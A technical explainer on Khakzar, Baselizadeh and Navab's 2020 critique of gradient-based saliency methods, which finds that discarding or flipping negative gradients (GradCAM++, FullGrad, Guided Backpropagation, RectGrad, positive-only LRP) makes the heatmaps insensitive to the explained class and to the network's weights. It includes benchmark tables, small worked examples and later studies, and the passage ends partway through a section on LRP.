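# Ashkan Khakzar's critique of positive gradient aggregation in saliency methods

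## What saliency maps claim to show, and how the critique tests them

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is a heatmap over an image meant to show how much each part of the image mattered to a neural network's output. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020), Ashkan Khakzar, Soroosh Baselizadeh and Nassir Navab of the Technical University of Munich argue that many popular methods for making these maps fail because they discard or flip negative gradients, which indicate what would lower a score. The paper is from the fifth Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on 17 July 2020. They posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 1 December 2020.

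### From pixels to class scores and back

The networks at issue are image classifiers, which take in an image as a grid of numbers and return a class score for each category they cover. The category with the highest score is the prediction. Khakzar and colleagues ran their measurements on VGG-16, a classifier with sixteen layers of learned weights. Thirteen of these layers are convolutional, meaning each has many small filters that slide across the layer's input. At every position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products. The resulting grid of values is the filter's activation map, or channel. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes the VGG design as a deep stack of 3×3 filters, which replaced the much larger filters of an earlier network.

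A ReLU follows each convolution. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last three layers of VGG-16 combine the final activation maps into class scores. The standard version produces 1,000 scores, one for each category in the annual competition built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

A gradient measures how a score changes when a pixel, or a value inside the network such as one cell of an activation map, changes slightly. The gradient of the "dog" score at a pixel is positive if brightening that pixel slightly raises the score and negative if it lowers it. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these gradients in a single pass from the score back to the pixels. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation leaves the gradient unchanged where the ReLU's input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Because this rule depends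 on the sign of the ReLU's input, not the gradient's, negative gradients can pass through ReLUs on the backward pass even though negative activations cannot on the forward pass.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this sweep into a saliency map. They began with a linear classifier, in which the score of a class is S(I) = w·I + b for an image I, a list of weights w and a constant b. The size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels. The map shows, for each pixel, the largest gradient among its red, green and blue values, ignoring the sign. They drop the sign only at the last step, after the full signed gradient has reached the image and its positive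 and negative parts have cancelled wherever they conflict.

Maps made this way tend to be noisy, as Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) point out in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, and much later work tried to produce cleaner ones. Khakzar and colleagues examine two families of such methods.

One family of saliency methods, which includes GradCAM, GradCAM++ and FullGrad, stops the backward pass at a layer inside the network and combines the gradients there, usually together with the activation maps, by summing over the channels. The critique targets positive aggregation, which makes the gradient information non-negative before the sum. A ReLU and an absolute value both do this, but with different results. If a channel has a gradient of −3 for "dog", a ReLU turns it into 0, so the channel drops out of the dog map. An absolute value turns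 it into +3, so a channel that lowers the dog score adds to the dog map. A signed sum would keep the −3, which would offset positive contributions from other channels.

The other family carries a signal all the way back to the pixels, as Simonyan and colleagues did, but changes the rules at the layers in between. Guided Backpropagation and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) belong to it. Within this family, Khakzar and colleagues object to positive propagation, which lets only positive signals pass from one layer to the next.

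### Why a convincing map is weak evidence

People usually judge a saliency map by looking at it. If the network's answer is "dog" and the map highlights the dog, the map seems right. But any procedure that picks out the main object would produce a map that seems right, even if the procedure had nothing to do with the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the output of several saliency methods with that of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, so its output cannot explain any prediction, yet that output looked strikingly similar to the maps from some of the methods. The paper also applied Guided Backpropagation to an X-ray from a contest in which networks estimate a child's age from the bones. The map for a trained network was virtually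 indistinguishable from the map for a network of the same design with random weights. A radiologist shown only the random network's map would see the bones clearly picked out and could easily conclude that the network had learned to read them.

A faithful map can also look wrong. For example, if a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) notes that the correct saliency maps are unknown, so there is nothing to check a map against.

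Khakzar and colleagues therefore require a map to have two properties before it can count as an explanation of a prediction, rather than trying to grade maps as right or wrong.

They take from Nie and colleagues the requirement of class sensitivity, which means that the map should change when a different output class is explained. If the maps for "dog" and "cat" are the same, they cannot explain why the network prefers one class to the other. Nie and colleagues fed VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the winning class and for other classes picked at random. The plain gradient map changed a great deal from class to class, but two methods with much cleaner maps produced nearly the same image every time. A comparison over 10,000 ImageNet images, with two random classes for each, gave the same result.

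Adebayo and colleagues require an explanation to be sensitive to the network's weights. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of what it does. The parameter randomisation test checks for this change. In a linear model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do.

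A program that drew random noise, with a new pattern for every class and every set of weights, would meet both requirements without explaining anything. Passing is therefore weak evidence for a method, and the 2020 paper's argument depends on what failing implies.

### The four measurements

Three of the measurements concern class sensitivity and use PASCAL VOC07, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around objects of 20 classes. The oldest is the pointing game. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced it. For each class present in an image, the experimenter uses the method to produce a map for that class and finds the map's brightest point. The point is a hit if it falls on an object of the class and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a class is the fraction of its points that are hits, and the final score is the average accuracy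 over the classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each box, partly to avoid putting coarse maps at a disadvantage.

The pointing game is easier than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on the 4,952 test images of VOC07, because photographers put things in the middle. The same method scores 42.6% on a harder subset, where objects of the class in question cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. The second condition is the important one for testing class sensitivity. If a photograph contains only a dog, the game can't distinguish a method that always finds the most prominent object from one that finds what the network used for "dog". Khakzar and colleagues therefore play the game on images that contain several object classes.

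A high score in the ordinary pointing game reflects both the ability to find objects and the ability to find the right object for the class. The restricted pointing game, the paper's own variant, separates these abilities by making only one map per image, for the network's top class, and scoring that map against every object in the image.

A photograph might show a dog and a cat standing apart, with "dog" as the network's top class. If a method is class-sensitive and locates objects well, its dog map peaks on the dog and its cat map peaks on the cat, so it scores two hits out of two in the original game. The restricted game uses the dog map for both animals, so the method hits the dog and misses the cat. If a method's maps instead peak on the dog whatever the class, it scores a hit for "dog" and a miss for "cat" in both games, because its dog and cat maps are identical.

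| Method | Original game | Restricted game |
|---|---|---|
| Peak moves with the class | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Peak always on the dog | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

A large drop in score between the games therefore indicates class sensitivity. This reverses the usual way of reading a benchmark, because a method that keeps its score in the restricted game is suspect. The possible drop grows with the number of classes. With three well-separated classes in the image, the ideal method would fall from 3 of 3 to 1 of 3.

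A small drop means little unless the original score is decent. A method whose peaks always land on the background scores zero in both games and shows no drop, though its maps might well change with the class. Boxes can also overlap. If the cat is lying against the dog, one point may fall inside both boxes, so even a map that ignores the class can get two hits out of two. Such overlaps raise the scores of class-blind methods in both games and shrink the drop for good methods.

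The max-min correlation, which Khakzar and colleagues adopted from work published earlier in 2020, uses the whole map rather than the single point used in the pointing games. For each image, they compute the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes and measure how similar they are. This is a lenient test because the most and least likely classes should have little in common, whereas the maps for "dog" and "cat" might reasonably both highlight some of the same fur.

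The comparison first converts each map into HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients). These divide a picture into small cells and record the directions in which brightness changes in each one, which roughly describes shapes and outlines. The "gradients" here are differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of the network. Similarity is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of features, averaged over VOC07. This correlation compares rank orders rather than raw values. An average near 1 means that the map barely depends on the class.

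Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, using HOG features with the Pearson correlation, a measure based on raw values. The average similarity was −0.0016. Unrelated pictures therefore score about zero, and HOG features alone don't produce values close to 1. A low value doesn't prove that a saliency map is good, because noise would also score low. That is a reason to read this number together with the pointing game, where noise does badly.

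The fourth measurement is the parameter randomisation test, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Khakzar and colleagues replace the weights of VGG-16 with random draws from N(0, 0.01), a narrow normal distribution centred on zero. They randomise the layers cumulatively, from the last to the first, and check how much the saliency map differs from the original.

The randomisation starts at the last layer, where the network separates its classes. Once that layer's weights are random, the "dog" score no longer has a learned connection with dogs, although the early filters still respond to edges as before. A map that depends on the network's decision should change at this first step. If it changes only when the randomisation reaches the early layers, it mostly showed what those filters respond to. If it never changes, the learned weights had no visible effect on it.

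The choice of similarity measure can affect the result. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network in this order, maps from the Integrated Gradients method still showed the outline of a bird after several stages. The maps also remained similar to the originals under a rank correlation that ignored signs. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

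Researchers still use the last-to-first procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a newer kind of image classifier. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the procedure's outcome can depend on the task chosen for the test.

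## Combining gradients at a layer: what is lost when the sign is lost

GradCAM, GradCAM++ and FullGrad discard signs at different points in the calculation. In the formulas below, Aₖ(p) is the value of channel k at position p of the chosen layer, and gₖ(p) is the gradient of the class score with respect to that value.

### Where each method drops the sign

GradCAM gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradients over the layer's Z positions. It then multiplies each activation map by its weight and adds up the results:

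wₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ gₖ(p)

map(p) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p))

GradCAM's weights can be negative, so its weighted sum of activation maps is signed. The ReLU applies only to the total, setting positions to zero where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. Khakzar and colleagues do not object to this ReLU, and they use GradCAM as their example of a method without positive aggregation.

The signed sum is easiest to justify at the last convolutional layer. Class activation mapping (CAM), GradCAM's predecessor, works on networks that total each final activation map over the image, multiply each total by a learned weight and add the results to get the class score. In such a network, the values of the signed map add up to exactly the class score. Leaving out the channels with negative weights would make the map's total larger than the score. In VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers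 after the last convolutional layer, the signed sum is only an approximation, and it gets worse at earlier layers.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted better maps of images that contain several objects of the same class. A channel that responds to a small area has a small average gradient, so its object fades from the GradCAM map. In their illustration, three channels active at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions get weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. GradCAM++ replaces the plain average with

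wₖ = Σₚ αₖ(p) · ReLU(gₖ(p))

where the coefficients αₖ(p) are meant to put large and small areas on an equal footing. This ReLU acts on every gradient before any summing. GradCAM++ has a final ReLU as well, but it changes nothing, since the weights and activations are already non-negative.

FullGrad starts by splitting the class score into signed contributions from the pixels and from the biases, which are constants that the layers add to their channels. To display these as a heatmap, it passes them through a post-processing step ψ that includes an absolute value:

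map = ψ(g₀ · x) + Σₗ Σₖ ψ(gₖ · bₗ)

Here x is the image, g₀ is the gradient at the pixels, bₗ is the bias of layer l, and the sum runs over all layers and channels. Because of the absolute value, evidence against "dog" brightens the saliency map for "dog".

### A small example

A made-up layer with two positions, one on a dog and one on a cat, shows how the two operations differ. Its dog channel is 1 at the dog and 0 at the cat, its cat channel is the reverse, and its fur channel is 1 at both. For the class "dog", the gradient is +1 at both positions on the dog channel and −1 at both on the cat channel. On the fur channel, it is +1 at the dog and −1 at the cat. For the class "cat", all the signs reverse.

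| Treatment of gradients | Weights for "dog" (dog, cat, fur) | "Dog" map (at dog, at cat) | "Cat" map (at dog, at cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average, as in GradCAM | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| ReLU before averaging | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Absolute value before averaging | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

With signed weights, the fur channel cancels out and the cat channel makes the cat position negative in the dog map, so the final ReLU removes it. With a ReLU on the gradients, the cat channel drops out of the dog map, but half of the fur channel's weight remains and adds some brightness to the cat. The maps for the two classes are then less distinct, but they can still be told apart. Taking the absolute value makes the maps identical, because the gradients for the two classes differ only in sign.

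Real gradients for two classes are not exact mirror images, so an absolute value need not erase the class completely.

### The ablations and their results

To isolate the effect, Khakzar and colleagues built variants of existing methods. GradCAM_Pos is GradCAM with an absolute value added during aggregation. They describe the change only in words, so the absolute value could apply to the individual gradients or to the averaged weights. In the example above, either choice makes the dog and cat maps identical.

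GradMid leaves out the activation maps and aggregates the gradients of one layer, again after making them non-negative. The cumulative versions add up the maps from all layers, as FullGrad does. The table gives the results on VGG-16, where the single-layer methods use the last convolutional layer.

| Method | Original pointing game (%) | Restricted pointing game (%) | Max-min correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
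| GradCAM (signed) | 74.1 | 48.9 | 0.03 |
| GradCAM++ (ReLU) | 66.2 | 54.1 | 0.37 |
| FullGrad (absolute value) | 58.4 | 50.5 | 0.48 |
| GradCAM_Pos (absolute value) | 60.4 | 58.1 | 0.69 |
| GradMid | 63.9 | 56.3 | 0.29 |
| Cumulative GradCAM_Pos | 58.1 | 56.2 | 0.92 |
| Cumulative GradMid | 64.1 | 56.3 | 0.36 |

GradCAM loses 25.2 points in the restricted game. GradCAM_Pos loses only 2.3, so its brightest point hardly depends on the class. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, because the two methods differ only in the absolute value. FullGrad is harder to interpret because, compared with GradCAM++, it uses an absolute value instead of a ReLU, biases instead of activations, and all layers instead of one. Khakzar and colleagues attribute its weaker class sensitivity to summing over layers, but the absolute value could account for some of it.

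The GradMid results are less severe than the paper's conclusion that positive aggregation breaks these methods implies. GradMid still loses 7.6 points in the restricted game, and its correlation is lower than GradCAM++'s. This is probably because GradMid doesn't use the activation maps, which are the same whichever class is being explained. GradCAM_Pos can only combine these maps with different non-negative weights.

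The paper doesn't compare GradMid with a signed version, but Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *There and Back Again*. On difficult VOC07 images, with VGG-16 and the best single layer for each method, taking the largest absolute gradient at each position scored 66.4% in the pointing game, while a signed sum scored 57.9%. Keeping the sign therefore doesn't help by itself. A gradient describes how the output would change if a feature became stronger, even if the feature is absent at that position. When they multiplied each gradient by its activation before summing, which removes the contribution of absent features, the signed sum scored 74.5%.

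### Sharper maps from earlier layers

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has only 14×14 positions for an image of 224×224 pixels, so GradCAM maps are coarse. Earlier layers have finer grids, but GradCAM produces arbitrary-looking maps there. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging step, which gives every position in a channel the same weight regardless of what is in that part of the image. If a channel responds to both dogs and cats, as many early channels do, a single weight can't separate them.

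With positive aggregation, GradCAM_Pos gives clean outlines of objects at every layer, and the outlines get sharper towards the input. But its max-min correlation also rises, from 0.69 at the last layer to 0.94 at block 4 of the network's five blocks, and to 0.98 or 0.99 at blocks 3 to 1. Khakzar and colleagues warn against treating these maps as high-resolution explanations, since in their view they no longer explain the prediction at all.

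The pointing game is less informative at these layers. GradCAM_Pos scores between 31.6% and 40.7%, and its scores barely differ between the two games. But always pointing at the centre would score higher, so this similarity means little. GradCAM++ at block 4 shows the problem most clearly. Its maps do change with the class, with a max-min correlation of only 0.23, but it scores 36.3% in the original game and 37.1% in the restricted one. Khakzar and colleagues observe that GradCAM++ maps from earlier layers contain arbitrary bright areas alongside the salient objects. Equal pointing scores can therefore come from a map that never changes or from one that changes without regard to where the objects are.

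The parameter randomisation test gives a similar ranking. GradCAM_Pos maps stay nearly the same as the weights become random, and GradCAM++ becomes less sensitive when applied to earlier layers. FullGrad is quite insensitive, and the cumulative version of GradCAM_Pos is the least sensitive of all. Maps from early layers do badly partly because the randomisation reaches those layers last. Until then, only the channel weights can change, and because they are non-negative, they can't make one channel cancel another.

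### The case for positive gradients

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had a reason for keeping only positive gradients. They wanted each channel's weight to reflect features that raise the class score, rather than features that suppress it. They also tested the choice. They multiplied each image by its saliency map, so that only the highlighted areas stayed visible, and fed the result back to VGG-16. A good map should preserve the network's confidence in its prediction. They then repeated the test on GradCAM++ with the ReLU on the gradients removed. These are the results on 2,510 VOC07 images:

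| Method | Average drop in confidence (lower is better) | Images where confidence rose (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 19.53% | 18.96% |
| GradCAM++ with negative gradients | 32.43% | 19.12% |
| GradCAM | 28.54% | 21.43% |

GradCAM's map preserved more confidence than the modified GradCAM++ map on 73.91% of the images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that positive gradients are critical for judging a channel's importance. But GradCAM also uses negative gradients, and it beat the modified version on every measure, so negative gradients alone can't explain the modified version's weaker results.

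The coefficients are a likely culprit. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, show that the formula used in practice simplifies to

αₖ(p) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(p) · Σ_q Aₖ(q))

where q runs over all positions in the channel. If the gradient is positive, the denominator is greater than 2 and the coefficient is well behaved. If the gradient is negative, the denominator can come close to zero and the coefficient can explode. On 10,000 images, Lerma and Lucas found values as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241. The ReLU in GradCAM++ discards exactly the gradients that can cause this. Removing it brought back the negative gradients and the unstable coefficients together, so the ablation can't tell their effects apart.

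Such extremes are rare, and most coefficients are close to 1/2. Rescaling a heatmap removes any constant factor, so GradCAM++ is nearly the same as GradCAM with a ReLU on its gradients. Lerma and Lucas call that simpler method GradCAM+. They had found it in existing software under the name "GradCAM", so some users of GradCAM may be getting positive aggregation without knowing it.

They compared the three methods on 4,219 images that VGG-16 classified correctly with confidence above 0.5. They measured the ratio between the network's outputs for two differently masked versions of the same image and took the geometric mean of these ratios. One column uses gradients of the class score, and the other uses gradients of the final probability.

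| Comparison | Gradients of the score | Gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ against GradCAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| GradCAM+ against GradCAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| GradCAM++ against GradCAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of GradCAM++'s advantage thus comes from positive gradients. This is good evidence that they help on the masking test, at least on average. But the ratios vary widely between images, and GradCAM does better on many images.

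The equivalence also helps interpret the 2020 results. If GradCAM++ is roughly GradCAM with a ReLU, then GradCAM, GradCAM++ and GradCAM_Pos form a nearly controlled comparison of three ways to treat the sign. The max-min correlation is 0.03 for the signed sum, 0.37 for the ReLU and 0.69 for the absolute value, which is the same order as in the three-channel example.

Both sides can be right because the masking test measures confidence in one class at a time. In the example, the ReLU map for "dog" leaves the dog fully visible and the cat dimly visible, which should barely reduce the network's confidence in "dog". The test never compares that map with the one for "cat". A map that was equally bright everywhere would leave the image unchanged and score a perfect average drop of zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by comparing GradCAM and GradCAM++ with equal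 areas of the image visible, and GradCAM++ did at least as well throughout. That rules out the size of the visible area as the explanation, but a map that always highlights the main object could still pass. They left a detailed study of images with several classes to future work.

### When filtering helps

Positive filtering can improve class sensitivity when the alternative ignores the sign. NormGrad, a method from Rebuffi and colleagues, uses a norm to measure the size of the gradients and activations at each position, which treats positive and negative values alike. Their "selective" version multiplies each gradient by its activation and sets negative products to zero before taking the norm. On difficult images with VGG-16, this raised the pointing score from 64.8% to 72.6%, close to the signed sum's 74.5%.

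Selective NormGrad also filters at a better point than GradCAM++. In the three-channel example, the fur channel's gradient for "dog" is negative at the cat, so the filter removes fur there, leaving the cat position at zero, and keeps fur at the dog. GradCAM++ merges the positions into one weight per channel, so the positive gradient at the dog brightens fur on the cat too. LayerCAM also applies positive gradients position by position, to get finer detail from earlier layers. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) includes LayerCAM in its review of 57 papers.

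Huang and Liu (2024) make a separate argument for absolute values at the pixels. In *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, they average the absolute gradients over several noisy copies of an image because they hold that a gradient's size matters whatever its sign. This is more plausible for pixels than for channels. Brightening a dog's black nose might lower the "dog" score, giving a negative gradient, although the nose is evidence for a dog. A higher value in a channel means more of the feature, so a negative gradient there does mean that the feature counts against the class. Huang and Liu acknowledge that absolute values may also amplify areas outside the object, and they add a filter to suppress those areas.

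### Recent evidence

Newer studies continue to find that keeping only positive gradients helps locate objects. *DEX-AR* (2026) applies a ReLU to gradients in models that generate text about images. This raised the overlap score between map and object from 24.54 to 33.05 in LLaVA, though the gains in two other models were 2 points or less.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, question whether the sign of a channel's weight means anything in an ordinary classifier. The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant δ to a channel's weight for every class shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But it also changes every class's map by δ times that channel's activation map, and a large enough δ can flip the weight's sign. Two networks with identical predictions could therefore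 have different signed maps.

To remedy this, Oh and Noh train a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, then set negative channel weights to zero. For CAM on VGG-16, zeroing these weights raised localisation accuracy on ImageNet, with the class given, from 53.92% to 59.57%. For GradCAM on ResNet-50, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.60% to 53.61%. Oh and Noh remove negative weights after averaging, whereas GradCAM++ removes negative gradients before averaging. In the three-channel example, their method gives "dog" weights of 1, 0 and 0 and produces the same map as GradCAM.

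Subtracting one class's signed map from another's removes the arbitrary constant, because it is the same in both. Gradients of the softmax probability include a similar correction, since they subtract a weighted average of all the classes' gradients. The contrastive version of GradCAM in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) uses these gradients and removes every ReLU.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) reports the result that conflicts most with the 2020 critique. It compared the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's two most likely classes, and a method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. On ImageNet images, GradCAM++ passed with VGG-19 and ConvNeXt, where the signed GradCAM failed. Both methods failed with ResNet-50, and with DenseNet both passed at one layer but failed at another.

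This test is harder to interpret than the max-min correlation. The two most likely classes may be two breeds that fit the same dog, and a faithful method could then reasonably highlight the same pixels for both. Arbitrary maps can also produce low overlap. When Williamson and colleagues masked the brightest 5% of pixels for VGG-19, confidence fell by an average of 0.102 for GradCAM++ and 0.133 for GradCAM, so the areas GradCAM++ highlighted mattered less to the prediction. Still, the overlap result shows that a signed sum doesn't guarantee class sensitivity. Their own method, CASE, passed the test with all four networks. It removes from the gradient whatever the class shares with the three classes the network most often confuses it with, then takes a signed sum of what remains.

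## Tracing only positive signals back to the pixels

GradCAM++ discards signs at a single layer, whereas Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and LRP apply a rule about signs at every layer on the way back to the pixels. In the versions that Khakzar and colleagues criticise, this rule always drops negative signals rather than making them positive.

### How each rule treats a negative signal

Take one unit after a ReLU, with activation a, and let R be the signal that reaches it from the layer above. The unit passes R on under these conditions, and otherwise passes zero:

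- Ordinary backpropagation: a > 0
- Guided Backpropagation: a · R > 0
- RectGrad: a · R > τ

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so Guided Backpropagation's condition holds only if the unit is active and the signal is positive. RectGrad also removes weak positive signals, and with τ = 0 it would be identical to Guided Backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) uses the recommended threshold, which zeroes the lowest 98%.

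For each method, Khakzar and colleagues built a counterpart without the preference for positive signals. Guided Backpropagation without its sign condition is just the plain gradient. For RectGrad they changed the condition to |a · R| > τ and called the result RectGrad_Mod. This absolute value does something quite different from the one in GradCAM_Pos or FullGrad. It only decides whether a signal passes, and a signal of −3 that passes is still −3. With τ = 1, the rules work out as follows:

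| Activation, incoming signal | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation | RectGrad | RectGrad_Mod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 2, −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.2, +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LRP works differently. It starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the pixels. These shares are called relevance. They pass through a ReLU unchanged, and the preference for positive signals comes in at the weights between the layers:

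Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) ] Rₖ

Here wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to unit k in the next layer, and wⱼₖ⁺ is the same weight with negative values set to zero. The parameter γ controls how much extra influence positive weights get. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and two inputs, which contributed +3 and −1 to it:

| γ | Share of the +3 input | Share of the −1 input |
|---|---|---|
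| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 |

The shares always add up to 1, but the negative share shrinks as γ grows, and in the limit of infinite γ only positive contributions count. This limit is also called LRP-α1β0 or the z⁺-rule, and it is equivalent to Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues introduced along with the pointing game. Setting γ to 0 gives LRP-0. In networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, LRP-0 equals the gradient multiplied by the input, so it is not an independent check on the plain gradient.

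Researchers still use the positive-only rules. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies Guided Backpropagation to heart recordings, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses LRP-α1β0 for some of its maps.

### What the counterparts change

| Method | Original pointing game (%) | Restricted pointing game (%) | Max-min correlation |
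|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 48.7 | 47.5 | 0.99 |
| Plain gradients | 52.7 | 45.1 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad | 51.2 | 50.0 | 0.99 |
| RectGrad_Mod | 59.5 | 53.8 | 0.72 |
| LRP, γ = ∞ | 50.6 | 50.0 | 0.99 |
| LRP-0 | 51.1 | 44.2 | 0.59 |

The positive-only methods lose between 0.6 and 1.2 points in the restricted game, while their counterparts lose between 5.7 and 7.6. This difference alone would be modest evidence, because none of the positive-only methods is much more accurate than a rule that always picks the centre of the image. The correlations are stronger evidence, because at 0.99 the maps for the most and least likely classes are nearly identical.

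The parameter randomisation test supports the same conclusion. RectGrad and LRP at infinity are as insensitive to random weights as Guided Backpropagation, and their maps still resemble the photograph, while the maps from all three counterparts change.

The counterparts do better, but Khakzar and colleagues concede that the plain gradient and the others still look class-insensitive on many images, and they leave the question to later work. The plain gradient's correlation of 0.44 is even higher than GradCAM++'s 0.37, and RectGrad_Mod, at 0.72, is slightly worse than GradCAM_Pos. Positivity therefore can't be the only cause of class insensitivity. Another cause is probably that the same units are active whichever class a method explains, so every class's signal travels back through the same paths. The display may also contribute, if the map shows only the size of each pixel's gradient and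 not its sign.

In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) found the same gap with a harder comparison. They compared the maps for VGG-16's top two classes on 50 photographs, ignoring signs, and found a correlation of 1.00 for positive-only LRP and 0.76 for LRP-0.

They also found a reason to prefer the positive rule. They blurred patches of each image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and compared the effects on the network's output. If a map is good, blurring the most relevant patches first should do much more damage. Positive-only LRP scored 0.431, LRP-0 scored 0.053 and a random map scored −0.001. Half of the relevance in an LRP-0 map is negative, and the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, so the positive and negative values largely cancel within a patch. Gibaru and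 Nyiri note that the test gives higher scores to maps that cover the object. GradCAM++'s results differed in the same way between tests of one class and comparisons of two.

### Why Guided Backpropagation copies the image

The 2020 paper reports these failures from experiments and does not derive them. Nie and colleagues had offered a theory of Guided Backpropagation two years earlier. They began with a small network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of output weights.

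A filter fires on a patch of the image if its output there is positive, which means the angle between the filter and the patch is less than 90 degrees. The gradient of a class score at the patch is the sum of the filters that fire, each multiplied by its output weight for the class.

Suppose a patch has two values, (1, 0), and the filters (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both fire. If both output weights are +1, the weighted sum of the filters is (1.2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. If the weights are +1 and −1, the sum is (0, 1.6), which has no component in the patch's direction.

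Guided Backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive output weights. When there are many random filters, their components perpendicular to an image patch cancel, while their components along the patch point the same way and add up. The sum approximately reproduces each patch, and therefore the whole image, whatever the class. In the plain gradient, about half the output weights are negative, so the components along the patch also cancel and the result is noise.

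Small filters make the image easy to copy. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues calculate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 filters did in a convolutional network.

Dropping negative signals alone isn't enough to recover the image. DeconvNet, an older method, drops them but ignores whether a unit was active, and it produces noise in the small random network. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window and so mostly selects active units, DeconvNet began to recover the image too.

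Training changes the result because the filters no longer point in all directions. Early filters respond mainly to edges, and later layers filter out more patches, so the map keeps the outline of the main object and loses the background. Nie and colleagues argue that the units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer all send back nearly the same picture, so any positive combination of them does too. They give little direct evidence that the units are this similar. They show that two randomly chosen units have similar histograms of weights, but units with the same spread of weights can still respond to different features.

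The experiments support the conclusion better. Randomizing the weights in the fully connected layers left the Guided Backpropagation map almost unchanged. Nie and colleagues also slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

### Why positive-only LRP forgets the class

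Sixt and colleagues attribute the failure of positive-only LRP to a different mechanism. Each LRP step multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix of shares. Under the positive-only rule, this matrix has no negative entries, and going back through several layers multiplies several such matrices together.

An example network has two units in each layer, and every layer uses the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7). Class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), and class B starts with all of it on the second, (0, 1).

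| Layers | Class A | Class B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.027 |

Both classes approach (3/7, 4/7), or about (0.429, 0.571). Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and after that many the gap would be below one millionth.

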